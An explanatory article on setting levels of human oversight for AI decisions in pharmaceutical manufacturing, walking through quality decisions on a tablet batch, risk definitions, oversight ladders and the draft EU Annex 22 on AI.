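# Levels of human oversight for AI decisions in regulated industries, set by the risk of each decision

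## Who makes quality decisions in a drug factory, and where AI enters

Human oversight of AI decisions is the role people keep in decisions that an AI system makes, prepares or influences. In regulated industries such as medicines, aviation and banking, laws and regulators already specify who must make certain decisions and what record that person must leave. A company that adopts AI therefore has to work out how much a person still does in each kind of decision. The person might decide, approve, hold a veto, handle only the exceptions, or take no part in the individual case. The usual principle is that people should do more where the risk is greater. To apply it, a company has to know which decisions it makes, who makes them today and what "risk" means. In pharmaceutical manufacturing, all three are defined unusually explicitly.

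### The rules of the factory

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the body of rules for making medicines, covering buildings, equipment, staff, ingredients, testing and extensive records. Most laboratory tests destroy the tablet, so a factory can test only a sample of each batch. It also needs evidence that staff made the batch in a way already shown to work. *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), reproduced in the eCFR with later amendments, sets the minimum US standard. The wider term GxP covers GMP and related rules for laboratories, clinical trials and safety monitoring.

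The quality unit is the part of a drug maker with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels, procedures and finished batches. It also reviews production records to make sure that no errors occurred or that someone fully investigated any that did. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2011) uses an older name, "quality control unit", and defines it as any person or organisational element that the firm designates for these duties, so in a small firm it could be one employee.

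The European Union also requires a named individual, the Qualified Person, to certify each batch before release. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), a chapter of the EU's GMP guide, is devoted to the role. According to GMP-Verlag's *What are the responsibilities of the Qualified Person*, that person ensures that the makers of each batch complied with national law, the product's marketing authorisation and GMP. Nobody could do all the underlying checks alone. The Qualified Person must perform a short list of duties personally but can delegate the work behind 21 others, given "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded", according to *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force*, a notice on a GMP training site.

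Validation is documented evidence that a process, test method or computer system does what its owner intends. For a laboratory method, the US rules require evidence of accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and reproducibility. Change control keeps that evidence valid over time. Before anyone alters a validated process or system, staff assess how the change could affect the product, decide whether to test or validate again, and obtain approval. The quality unit must be among the approvers of any change to a production procedure.

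### One batch, four decisions

In a hypothetical example, a batch of tablets has left the tablet press and is in quarantine while an analyst measures how much active ingredient the tablets contain. The analyst uses a liquid chromatograph, which separates the components of a dissolved sample and measures each one.

The first decision is whether the instrument is working properly. In the system suitability test, the analyst injects a reference solution of known strength at intervals during the run and checks drift, noise and how closely the readings repeat. If the readings fall within the limits, the analyst accepts the check and continues. If they don't, staff should set aside all the data from the suspect period, according to *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), a non-binding guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration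 (FDA). Accepting a pass takes seconds and happens many times a week, but it still leaves a record containing the complete instrument data, the analyst's dated initials, and the initials or signature of a second person who has reviewed the originals.

Someone reading a batch's production record notices that the granules stayed in the dryer 40 minutes past the time limit. This is a deviation, a departure from an approved procedure or limit. US rules require the firm to record and justify deviations, and they allow an overrun like this one if it does not compromise the quality of the product. Companies' own procedures, rather than the regulation, usually class deviations as minor, major or critical. Typically a quality specialist picks the class after talking to production, and the choice determines how deep the investigation goes and who must sign it off. The deviation report records the event,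 the class and the reasoning.

Then the chromatograph gives 93.1 per cent of the labelled amount, below the approved minimum of 95. The third decision is who investigates this out-of-specification result, which FDA guidance partly determines. The analyst keeps the test solutions and tells the laboratory supervisor, who reviews the method with the analyst and then checks the raw data, the calculations, the instrument, the reference standards and solvents, and the method's past performance. Clear evidence of a laboratory error invalidates the result. Without it, the quality unit opens a full-scale investigation and involves any departments the problem might implicate, such as manufacturing, maintenance or engineering.

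The choice of person and departments remains open, as does how fast they start. Speed matters because the laboratory can check the original solutions for a dilution error or a faulty injection only while it still has them. The written record of a full investigation must give the reason for it, the manufacturing steps that may be at fault, an actual or probable cause, any earlier occurrences and the corrective action.

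Suppose the supervisor extracts the retained material again and finds that the first extraction left some of the drug behind. The low result is invalidated, a retest passes, and the laboratory now has to examine whether its method was properly validated. If the investigation had confirmed the low result, the rules would have required the firm to reject the batch, or to reprocess it and show that it then met every standard. Either way, the investigators would have had to check other batches that might have the same fault.

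The fourth decision is whether to release the batch. In the United States, the quality unit must first review and approve all of the batch's production and control records, and the laboratory must confirm that the product meets its final specifications, including the identity and strength of each active ingredient. In the EU, the Qualified Person certifies the batch. Release has the largest record of the four decisions because it includes the laboratory data, deviation report and investigation from the other three.

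### What "risk" means here

Drug regulators and companies agree common guidelines, including a shared definition of risk, through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q9 (R1) on quality risk management* (2023) defines risk as "the combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that ...", a definition taken from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to covering safety in standards. Harm means damage to health, including from a loss of product quality or from a medicine being unavailable. A hazard is a potential source of harm. An assessor asks what might go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences would be.

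Some scoring tools count detectability, the ability to discover that a hazard exists, as a third factor beside severity and probability, although it is not part of the definition of risk. Better detection can lower the probability of harm whether or not a tool scores it separately.

The overlong drying shows how severity, probability and detectability are judged. Overdried granules (the hazard) might give tablets that dissolve too slowly, and patients would then absorb too little of the drug (the harm). Severity depends on the medicine, since too little of an anticoagulant can lead to a stroke, while too little of an antacid would probably cause only discomfort. Probability depends on how often 40 extra minutes changes the granules enough to matter, which the firm may or may not know from development work. Detectability is good if a dissolution test on the finished tablets would show the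 fault, and poor if the fault appears only after a year on the shelf.

The second risk in the same event, and the more important one for oversight, is that whoever classifies the deviation gets the class wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory records 1,000 deviations a year, 50 of them serious, and an AI classifier labels 4 per cent of the serious ones as minor. That is two serious deviations mislabelled each year. If the person reviewing the batch record notices half of such mistakes, one a year gets through. Whether that is tolerable depends on severity. The classifier's overall accuracy, the number a vendor is most likely to quote, hardly matters to that judgement, because a tool that called every deviation minor would be right 95 per cent of the time in this factory.

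The guideline also says that effort and formality should increase with the uncertainty, importance and complexity of the matter, and that a lack of resources does not justify doing less. It allows rule-based decisions, where a procedure already determines what happens and no new risk assessment is needed. Accepting a passing suitability test is almost entirely rule-based, since people exercised their judgment when they set the limits, but releasing a batch with an unusual deviation on file is far from rule-based. Even so, the European Medicines Agency text defines a "decision maker" as a person with competence and authority, which excludes machines.

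### Where AI enters

Drug factories have long used automation, and US rules already let it replace some human work. Automated equipment can weigh an ingredient or calculate a yield while one person confirms that it worked properly. Otherwise, one person must do the work and a second must check it. In the eCFR text, this allowance covers only listed tasks, which do not include the second-person review of laboratory records. The rules also grade oversight of computer systems in general to a limited extent, because the amount of checking on inputs and outputs depends on the system's complexity and reliability.

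AI extends automation to work that used to need judgement. *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing*, from IFPMA, the trade body for research-based drug companies, describes image models that inspect filled injectables and reject fewer good units than older software, "digital twins" that predict how a process will run, and generative AI that drafts reports for trained staff. *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025) reviews language tools closer to the four decisions, which group similar deviation reports, point to root causes and suggest corrective actions. According to the review, it is common in batch release and deviation management for the AI to recommend and a person to make the final decision.

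It is hard to tell how widely drug factories use AI. Romero-Obon and colleagues report that 35 per cent of companies are piloting or using it in continuous process monitoring, but their sources are a consultancy report and business and trade articles, so the figure is a rough guide at best. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) lists manufacturing uses that companies have raised with EU regulators, including visual inspection, shelf-life prediction and robots for sterile areas. Most entries are a line or two long and keep the tool confidential, and several cover uses that companies were only exploring, so the list is good evidence of interest but not of routine use.

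Three distinctions between kinds of AI matter for what follows.

A static model stays as the firm validated it until someone changes it under change control. An adaptive model keeps learning from new data, so the model in use in June may differ from the one the firm validated in January. IFPMA notes that GMP has conventionally assumed "locked" algorithms and that most current manufacturing applications use them.

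A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input, while a probabilistic one may not. For example, a chatbot that picks its words partly by chance can describe the same deviation as minor on one occasion and major on another. Deterministic models are easier to test, and their decisions are easier to reconstruct for an inspector, but their outputs can still be wrong. A language model can be static, meaning that nothing in it changes from day to day, and still vary its answers. The draft EU Annex 22 on AI would allow only models that are both static and deterministic in critical uses.

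The third distinction is between a model that classifies and an AI agent. A classifier attaches a label, which has no effect until a person or another program acts on it. An agent plans steps and carries them out through tools. It might read the deviation, open an investigation, assign it to an engineer, write to the batch record and change the status of the batch. A firm can oversee a classifier by having someone read the label before anything is done with it, but for an agent it has to choose the steps at which the agent must stop for review. US rules already require controls so that only authorised personnel change production and control records, and this requirement bears directly on any agent with write access.

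### Why the decision is the unit

One AI system can be involved in all four decisions. For example, a single assistant might have access to the laboratory software, the deviation files and the batch records. Giving each system one risk rating and one level of oversight would be simpler, but may not suit every decision it is involved in.

| Decision | What the assistant produces | What a wrong output can lead to |
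|---|---|---|
| Accepting a passing suitability test | "Pass", after comparing readings with fixed limits | The analyst relies on an unfit instrument, though the second reviewer may notice |
| Classifying a deviation | "Minor", from a written description | Staff investigate too little and miss a fault in the process |
| Assigning an out-of-specification investigation | A name and a department | The wrong team loses days, and perhaps the original test solutions |
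| Releasing the batch | "No open issues", from the whole file | Patients receive a defective medicine |

The software is the same in every row, so its rating has to depend on the decision it is used for. A single rating strict enough for the last row would require a person to re-approve every routine instrument check, and one relaxed enough for the first would allow medicines to be released on the basis of a summary. Regulators and industry have been moving towards the same view. IFPMA describes how they first assessed manufacturing models by their impact on product quality, then by their "context of use", the job the model is given, and then by "model risk", which covers how much the model influences a decision and the consequences of that decision. Its example is the digital twin, which carries a different level of risk when it is part of the system that controls production than when planners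 use it for scheduling.

Security, the quality of training data and the control of new versions have to be managed for the system as a whole. Setting oversight separately for each decision also has a weakness. If the same assistant wrongly calls the deviation minor and later summarises the file for release, the summary can repeat that mistake as a settled fact, and the two steps are no longer independent checks. A firm that grades oversight by decision still has to identify which decisions share a model.

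Decisions differ in four factors. Effect on product quality is how directly a wrong decision could change the medicine a patient takes. Regulatory consequences are what the law requires for the decision, including who must make it and what the firm must report. Reversibility is whether the firm can undo the decision before harm occurs, and how quickly and completely. Novelty is how much the case differs from those the firm has handled before and those in the data behind the AI.

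## The levels of human oversight

Those four factors can set a level of oversight only if the levels are distinct. The levels differ mostly in who starts an action and what happens if the responsible person does nothing. Inaction is common because the people who oversee a factory's decisions go home at night, sit in meetings and fall behind on their queues.

### Five levels defined

| Level | Who starts the action | If the person does nothing | What the record must show |
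|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides | The person, after looking at information from the AI | Nothing happens | What the AI displayed, who decided, when and why |
| Human approval | The AI recommends, and a named person's agreement starts the action | Nothing happens | The recommendation and its evidence, the approver, the time, and any change the approver made |
| Veto window | The AI | The action stands once the window closes | When the AI acted, whom it notified, when the window opened and closed, and any veto |
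| Exception handling | The AI inside set limits, a person outside them | Inside the limits the action stands; outside them the case waits | The limits in force, where the case fell, and who resolved it if it was an exception |
| No person in the individual case | The AI | The action stands | The input, the output, the model version, and who authorised the AI to make this type of decision |

If the AI only retrieves past deviations on the dryer where the tablet granules stayed too long, and a quality specialist then picks the class herself, a person has made the decision. The record still has to preserve what the AI displayed, because a list that left out the one serious precedent could have steered her towards "minor".

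Under human approval, the AI proposes "minor" and the specialist accepts, changes or refuses it. The deviation has no class until she does. The screen may look much the same as before, but she is now checking the AI's judgement instead of forming her own.

With a veto window, the AI's decision stands unless a person objects within a set time. For example, the AI might class a deviation as minor, and a person might have eight hours to object. The firm can delay the action until the window closes, which lets the person object before anything happens. It can also let the AI act at once and allow a person to reverse the result, which avoids the delay but makes the veto useful only to the extent that the result can be reversed. With either design, if nobody responds, the firm should not record the decision as "approved".

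Exception handling depends on limits that people set in advance. These can be fixed numbers, such as the permitted range in a suitability test, or thresholds for the model's confidence in its answer. Confidence thresholds protect less, because a deviation that the model misjudges with high confidence never reaches a person. The cases that do reach a person are unusual. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the "classic" approach in industrial processes, which leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. She argued that automation may expand the problems with human operators instead of eliminating them, partly because operators who seldom run a process lose the skill they need when it goes wrong.

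At the last level, the AI acts without anyone reviewing individual cases. People still choose the task, authorise the AI to do it, monitor its results in bulk and can switch it off. This level might suit a task such as updating a chart of how heavily the laboratory uses each instrument.

### Ladders from control engineering

The best-known scale of this kind has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people operate remote-controlled undersea vehicles, especially their manipulators and sensors, when a computer does part of the work. The levels are now most familiar in the wording of *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

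At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto it before acting. From level 7 up, the computer acts by itself. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

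Levels 2 and 3 leave the decision with the person. Levels 4 and 5 both amount to human approval, and differ in whether the person or the computer then does the work. Level 6 is a veto window that delays the action. Level 7 is also a veto window if the person has a fixed time to reverse the action after hearing of it. Otherwise no person takes part in the case, as at levels 8 to 10. The highest levels differ in what the computer tells people. These differences matter less in a drug factory, where the firm has to keep a record whether or not the computer sends anyone a message.

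Exception handling is a rule for sorting decisions, so that routine ones go to a high rung of the ladder and the rest to a low one. Exception handling has no rung of its own because the ladder describes one decision at a time.

Parasuraman and colleagues also saw that a single scale doesn't show which parts of the work are automated. They divided the work into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out) and graded the automation of each from low to high. In a batch release, for example, software might collect every laboratory result and pick out the abnormal ones without human help, then recommend release, while a person changes the batch's status by hand. Automation is then high for the first two functions, moderate for selecting the decision and low for carrying it out.

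A firm could accurately call that arrangement human approval, even though the approver works from information that the software collected and selected without human involvement. The five levels best fit the steps where decisions are made and carried out. For the steps where information is collected and selected, a firm has to ask separately what the AI can leave out.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

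Lawyers and policymakers mostly describe human oversight in terms of loops. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote in 2019, recommend human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches. *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a commentary by the law firm Kramer Levin, quotes the definition of human-in-the-loop as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system", and notes that this is often neither possible nor necessarily desirable.

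The expert group's wording requires only that a person be able to step in on every deviation, so someone who seldom does would still satisfy it. In the strict sense, a human in the loop must act on each case before the decision takes effect, so the term applies only when a person decides or approves each case. A human on the loop monitors the system and can intervene, but does not have to act on each case. This describes veto windows, and also the way exception handling treats routine cases.

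Human-in-command is the least settled of the terms. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) matches human-in-command, human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop to degrees of risk, with examples from clinical trials. In the human-in-command example, an AI predicts safety risks and a researcher approves, modifies or rejects its recommendations. In the human-in-the-loop example, which the paper assigns to high and medium risk, an AI screens potential participants and a researcher reviews the selection. Both are human approval as defined above, and it is hard to see what a firm would do differently in the two cases. The low-risk example, human-on-the-loop, is exception handling, in which the AI processes reports of non-serious side effects and flags those it cannot resolve, such as reports where the seriousness or cause is in doubt.

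In Principle's legal commentary *Human oversight of AI systems* uses "human-in-command" in almost the opposite sense. If an AI system set employees' pay rises, people would check that the system as a whole kept to a defined level of parity, but would not examine individual decisions. The phrase can therefore mean either that a researcher rules on each recommendation or that nobody reviews individual cases. Staff following a company procedure that relied on it would not know which was required.

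### Two schemes for drug makers

*AI Maturity Model for GxP Application* (Erdmann, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2022), published by the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), an industry body, describes a model with two scales. One of them, "control design", has five stages. In stage 1, the system runs in parallel with the normal process and may display recommendations. In stage 2, it runs the process, but an operator must actively approve the output, such as a computer-generated report. In stage 3, the operator can interrupt the system and revise its output. In stage 4, the system checks whether its inputs and outputs lie within the range of past data, and it stops and prompts a person for input if the incoming data are clearly outside that range. In stage 5, it also corrects itself, for instance by changing how it weights its variables.

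Stages 2 and 4 closely match human approval and exception handling, respectively. Stage 3 is a veto with no deadline, so a firm that adopted it would still have to decide when an output becomes final. Stage 5 mainly concerns how the system changes, though in practice no person would be involved in most cases.

On paper, a stage 1 system has no direct influence on quality decisions, so the model requires no validation for it. But Erdmann and colleagues warn that if a system gives advice for a long time, the firm needs safeguards to stop operators from using the results to justify decisions. Once operators do that, the AI is informing or even recommending decisions, and the reason for skipping validation no longer applies.

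In 2022 they knew of no system in pharmaceutical production at stages 4 or 5. ISPE has since published a full guide to AI. One of the benefits listed in the announcement, *New GAMP® Guide Addresses Challenges Posed by AI-Enabled Computerized Systems*, is help in choosing designs that suit a firm's maturity and experience.

The proposal closest to the five levels is *D3*, from ZONTAL, which sells software for laboratory data. D3 is part of a set of design principles that ZONTAL's *The ICAD Vision* dates to 2026. Its levels are informational, advisory, supervised, conditional and autonomous. A firm chooses between them based on GxP classification (whether the decision affects product quality, patient safety or data integrity), regulatory impact, novelty and reversibility, which are in substance the four factors already introduced. ZONTAL offers no data on how a firm should weigh these factors,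 and it has a commercial interest in the answer, since its *AI-Enabled Decisions* advertises "Configurable Autonomy" as a product feature.

| Level | Sheridan and Verplank | Erdmann and colleagues | ZONTAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides | 2–3 | Stage 1, if staff use the output | Informational |
| Human approval | 4–5 | Stage 2 | Advisory |
| Veto window | 6, and 7 with a fixed time to reverse | Stage 3, with a time limit added | Supervised |
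| Exception handling | No equivalent | Stage 4 | Conditional |
| No person in the individual case | 7 without that time, and 8–10 | Stage 5, roughly | Autonomous |

ZONTAL illustrates the scheme with a quality-control laboratory that uses three of the levels in one workflow. At the conditional level, suitability tests that pass go through automatically, while a failure halts the run and alerts the quality-control manager. At the advisory level, which covers batch release, the AI compiles the results, checks them against the specifications and makes a recommendation, and a qualified reviewer approves. At the supervised level, which covers out-of-specification results, the AI picks an analyst by expertise and workload, and the manager has four hours to reassign the investigation before the assignment takes effect.

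Elsewhere on the same page, the example of supervised operation is an AI that sends a passing suitability test on to the next step, with 24 hours for review. In that example, the AI acts first and a person may reverse the step later, whereas the four-hour window delays the assignment. The label "supervised" covers both designs, although they expose the firm to different risks.

The page is also inconsistent about the suitability test. It first says that routing a passing result can run autonomously, then lists that routing as supervised, and makes approval of a passing test conditional in the worked example. A firm that copied the page would have to decide which level it wanted, because giving someone notice and 24 hours to object differs materially from having nobody look at a pass. Different laboratories could reasonably choose different levels, and configurability is the selling point.

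The more useful part of the proposal is its test for a finished system, which a firm can meet without buying ZONTAL's software. For every type of decision, the firm should be able to identify the level of oversight, produce a documented reason for it that cites the decision's regulatory classification and risk, and adjust the level through a controlled configuration change without new code.

### Capability, validation and accountability

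The firm chooses the oversight level for a decision, and the AI's capability does not settle that choice. Poor capability is a good reason to keep people closely involved, but a firm needs more than a capable model to justify removing them. For example, the law may still require a named person to approve a very capable model's output, while a crude check against two fixed limits can run unsupervised. The numbering and terminology of some schemes obscure this distinction. ZONTAL says it adapted its levels from those that the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) uses for self-driving vehicles, where a higher number means that the vehicle does more of the driving. ISPE's term "maturity" likewise suggests that firms should aim for higher levels. ZONTAL does, however, criticise talk of self-driving laboratories for treating the ability to automate as readiness to operate under GxP rules.

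The amount of validation a system needs is also separate from its oversight level, although the two affect each other. The second scale in the model from Erdmann and colleagues describes how the AI changes over time, from fixed algorithms, through models that staff retrain by hand, to systems that learn independently. Together, the two scales place a system in one of six validation levels. The lowest level requires no validation. The highest covers systems that keep learning by themselves, for which no validation concept existed in 2022.

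The worked example follows one system as it develops. At first, a person checks every case handled by a locked, or static, model. When people later stop checking every case, the system stays at validation level III, though the firm may add sample checks. The model then gains the ability to signal when it needs retraining, which raises validation to level IV but doesn't change what a person does in each case. The firm now has to monitor the model's quality in use and, depending on the control design, validate how people override it.

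Under the draft of the EU's Annex 22 on AI, the human oversight a model needs depends partly on how well it has been tested. According to *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?*, an explainer from the training organisation ECA, a firm whose model informs an operator's decision should describe the operator's responsibilities, keep records, and monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. Someone may also have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the firm has tested the model. The wording could still change. After about 1,300 public comments, the EU medicines agency was revising the draft and expected to publish the final document by the end of the year (EMA, 2026).

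A set of AI principles from the FDA lists validation, risk mitigation and oversight separately, and makes all three proportionate to the context of use and the model's risk. This approach seems right. Human review can make up for some missing tests, but a reviewer's approval of each output is not evidence that the model works.

Legal accountability does not depend on the oversight level either. A Qualified Person who certifies a batch in the EU answers for that certification whether she read the file herself or relied on other people's work. A firm that removes people from a decision still answers for the result. Adding a person to a decision can expose that person to blame. Kandikatla and Radeljić discuss the "moral crumple zone", in which clinicians and patients take the blame for failures that began in an opaque AI system. They conclude that adding people to the decision cycle does not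 resolve who is accountable and may create new gaps in accountability.

The philosophical paper *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that an overseer is effective only with enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. It equates the first three conditions with moral responsibility. A person who signs off on a decision without the power to stop it, or without seeing the relevant facts, can therefore be legally answerable for it without being morally responsible.

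### Hard cases

Suppose the specialist approves the AI's "minor" classification two seconds after it appears. This counts as human approval because nothing happened until a named person agreed. Whether two seconds is long enough to check the classification depends on the task. It is enough to see that a reading of 99.8 lies between 98 and 102, but not to read a two-page deviation report. She may have read the report beforehand, so the record should include when she opened it as well as when she approved the classification.

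The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, considers oversight meaningful when it is active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, rather than a procedural formality. A specialist who clicks to accept a recommendation without having read the report does not meet that standard. A guest column in the trade publication Clinical Leader (2026) adds that the reviewer must have clear authority and the ability to alter the outcome. A specialist whose manager complains whenever she refuses a recommendation can alter the outcome but has little authority.

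Reviewers may approve recommendations without reading them because their workload is too heavy. The law firm DLA Piper points out that the organisation using an AI system controls who reviews the system's decisions, how much time they have, how they are trained and how their productivity is measured. If a specialist receives 240 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, she has at most two minutes for each. Disabling the approval button for 30 seconds would delay her but wouldn't make her read the case. The organisation could give her fewer cases, or it could acknowledge that the decisions are effectively made without human involvement and consider whether the risk allows that.

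A veto window gives a person time to stop or reverse an AI's action, but it can fail even when everyone follows the procedure. For example, an AI might assign an out-of-specification investigation at 10 pm, with ZONTAL's four-hour window for objections, after the manager has gone home at 6 pm. The assignment takes effect at 2 am, and she finds it at 8 am. Nobody was available to object, so the assignment had no human oversight, whatever level the procedure names. A record of only the notice, the start and end of the window, and the absence of a veto would look the same if she had read and accepted the assignment. The record should also show whether an authorised person was on duty and opened the notice.

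Counting only working hours would restore the veto, but the window would close at noon, 14 hours after the AI made the assignment, and by then the laboratory might no longer have the original test solutions. A deputy on the night shift would keep the delay to four hours. The firm could also let the assignment take effect immediately and give the manager until noon to change it. The EDPS considers oversight during operation, when someone can still intervene before an output takes effect, potentially the most consequential kind. That is plainly right for releasing a batch, but an assignment should probably take effect immediately. If the manager disagrees in the morning, the firm has lost some hours of one analyst's work, and the solutions are safe if that analyst has already secured them.

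Batch-record review limited to flagged exceptions is harder to classify, because it involves several decisions with different levels of oversight. Suppose an AI model flags 15 of a record's 2,000 entries, and a reviewer judges those 15 and then approves the batch. The batch as a whole gets human approval, and a person decides on the flagged entries, but the model alone decides that the other 1,985 need no review. If the model missed a faulty entry, the reviewer can judge all 15 flags correctly and still approve a faulty batch. A filter with fixed limits can also miss faults, but people chose those limits and can state exactly what would pass.

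Sample checks are of limited help. Erdmann and colleagues call for them, with the fraction set by risk, when people no longer control every output of a system that takes part in its own retraining. A firm could do the same here. If the reviewer also reads 100 of the unflagged entries at random, the chance of finding the one fault in that batch is about 5 per cent. Over 50 batches with one missed fault each, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 92 per cent. The checks will therefore probably show, in time, that the model misses faults, but by then the firm may have released most of those batches.

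## Effect on product quality

Effect on product quality, the first of the four factors, is how directly and how severely a wrong AI output changes the medicine a patient receives. Directness depends on the controls between the output and the patient. Severity is the harm the patient suffers if none of those controls stops the error. A faulty entry that a reviewer misses can ruin one batch but not affect another.

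### One wrong prediction, three uses

Suppose the tablet factory has a model that uses moisture readings and machine settings to predict how fast the finished tablets will dissolve. When granules have spent too long in the dryer, the tablets will dissolve too slowly, but the model still predicts a normal rate.

If development scientists used the model to choose a drying time, the flaw could lead them to choose one that is too long. They would still make trial batches, test the tablets and validate the process before any patient took a tablet. In routine production, operators might use the model as an early warning while the laboratory continued to test tablets from every batch. The flaw would prevent the warning, but the laboratory could still fail the batch. If the factory instead dropped the laboratory test and released batches based on the model's prediction, the quality unit would still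 review the file, but it would contain a normal prediction and nothing to contradict it.

In a hypothetical example, the model misses one slow-dissolving batch in ten and the laboratory test misses one in twenty. If the two checks fail for unrelated reasons, together they miss one in 200. Without the laboratory test, one slow-dissolving batch in ten reaches patients. But a model trained on the laboratory's past results may have learned the laboratory's errors too, and then both checks could pass the same bad batch.

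An effect is direct when no later, independent control would probably catch the error. Firms tend to count any human approval as a control, even one that is unlikely to catch the error. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool proposed a risk class for each deviation, which the quality team then approved. When he and the client compared several months of results, they found that the tool had rated every deviation from one packaging site medium or low, although some should have been high. The tool had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site and relied on words such as "sterile". Each classification had looked plausible to the people who approved it. This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, with no count of the deviations, but it clearly shows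 human approval failing to catch errors.

A firm needs to judge the severity of an effect separately from its directness because adding controls doesn't change severity. Adding a test or a competent reviewer can make an effect less direct, but a firm can rarely make it less severe without changing the product.

### Low, medium and high impact

Drug regulators and companies graded models by their effect on quality well before AI was common in factories. Guidance from ICH (2011) gives three example classes. Low-impact models typically support product or process development, such as choosing a formulation. Medium-impact models help assure product quality but are not the sole indicator of it. High-impact models make predictions that are significant indicators of product quality.

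The dissolution model would fall into a different class for each of its three uses. ICH gives a similar example, a statistical model that monitors production data for unusual variation. That model is probably medium impact while the firm keeps its traditional release test, and high impact if it supports a substitute for that test.

The class then determines how much evidence the firm needs. For a high-impact model, ICH suggests setting acceptance criteria suited to the model's purpose, testing the model on batches not used to build it, and comparing it with the reference method when the firm introduces it and again later as appropriate. Firms can decide case by case which of these steps a medium-impact model needs, and they can discuss in their submissions to regulators how other controls make up for uncertainty in its predictions. Low-impact models typically need no continuing verification.

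The medium and high classes overlap, because a model that is a significant indicator of quality but not the only one meets both definitions. The classes also don't account for how severe the consequences of a defect would be, so a model that replaces the dissolution test is high impact whether the tablet is an anticoagulant or an antacid.

Tina Kiang, who directs the division of regulations and guidance in the FDA's pharmaceutical quality office, advised firms to consider "model influence" and "decision consequence" before deciding how much evidence a model needs (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA official offers tips on leveraging AI in drug manufacturing*). These two parts of model risk correspond closely to directness and severity.

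Kiang also pointed to a 2024 journal article, *An Examination of Process Models and Model Risk Framework for Pharmaceutical Manufacturing*, which Eglovitch attributes to FDA staff and officials from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The article considers how firms can use process models to design and control manufacturing, and how a risk framework can guide them in validating and maintaining those models. Its case studies are hypothetical, so they can show a firm how to apply the framework but are not evidence that firms that apply it release fewer faulty batches.

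EMA's *Preliminary QIG considerations regarding pharmaceutical process models* uses a longer list of factors: the model's role in the control strategy (the planned set of controls on a product), the frequency of any additional monitoring, the model's performance, and the potential consequences of a wrong decision. In its comments on the document, EFPIA, the European federation of research-based drug companies, asked whether a high-impact model could pose only a medium or low risk once the overall control strategy is considered.

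A firm that replaces its dissolution test with a model might run both in parallel for the first 50 batches, so that the laboratory can still catch the model's mistakes. When the parallel testing stops, the risk rises even though the model has not changed. A firm that set the level of oversight during the trial would then need to set it again.

### What draft Annex 22 would allow

*Annex 22*, the draft EU annex on AI, has two classes, while ICH has three. The European Commission and PIC/S, a cooperation scheme for medicines inspectorates in and beyond Europe, consulted on the draft from 7 July to 7 October 2025. It covers models trained on data and used in critical applications, meaning those "with direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity".

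| Type of model | Critical application | Non-critical application |
|---|---|---|
| Static and deterministic | Allowed, subject to the draft's tests and controls | Outside the draft's scope |
| Adaptive or probabilistic | Excluded | No specific rule |
| Generative, including language models | Excluded | Allowed if qualified staff take responsibility for the outputs |

The draft uses "human-in-the-loop" for the arrangement in the last cell, where qualified and trained staff must always be responsible for ensuring that the outputs suit their intended use. This is looser than the strict sense of the term, because the clause does not require anyone to act on each output.

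The draft also does not require a person to approve every output of a permitted model in a critical application. Its clauses on human reviewers apply where a firm has tested the model less and relies on an operator's decision instead. A static, deterministic model that passes full testing could therefore make critical decisions without anyone reviewing individual cases.

Severity has only a limited role. PIC/S would have firms scale their testing and other work to the risk, but the exclusions depend on the type of model and how direct its impact is. Read literally, they treat a model that judges the colour of an antacid tablet the same as one that judges the sterility of an injection.

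The exclusions were a major theme of the roughly 1,300 comments on the draft. Many respondents opposed outright bans on particular technologies, such as language models, according to *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026). EMA had finished reviewing the comments by April 2026. At a meeting in February, industry associations had asked regulators to consider generative AI even in critical applications, if a robust risk-based framework supported it. Regulators had no position on the request at the time, according to the meeting notes (EMA, 2026).

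EMA then held an expert workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with an open session on the first day and a closed review by the drafting group on the second. It invited academics, regulators and experts nominated by industry, but its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics to speakers from industry associations. The companies that wanted the exclusions relaxed therefore had a large part in presenting the evidence.

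Many of the questions were about guardrails, which are controls that block, flag or contain a model's bad outputs. In *Good manufacturing practice*, the page that announced the workshop, EMA asked how reliably guardrails can deal with fabricated data and incorrect recommendations, what should happen when they fail, and how much human oversight a firm still needs once they are in place. It also asked whether there are "classes of critical decisions where no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient", and whether guardrails could take so much effort that firms should not use generative AI for certain critical functions.

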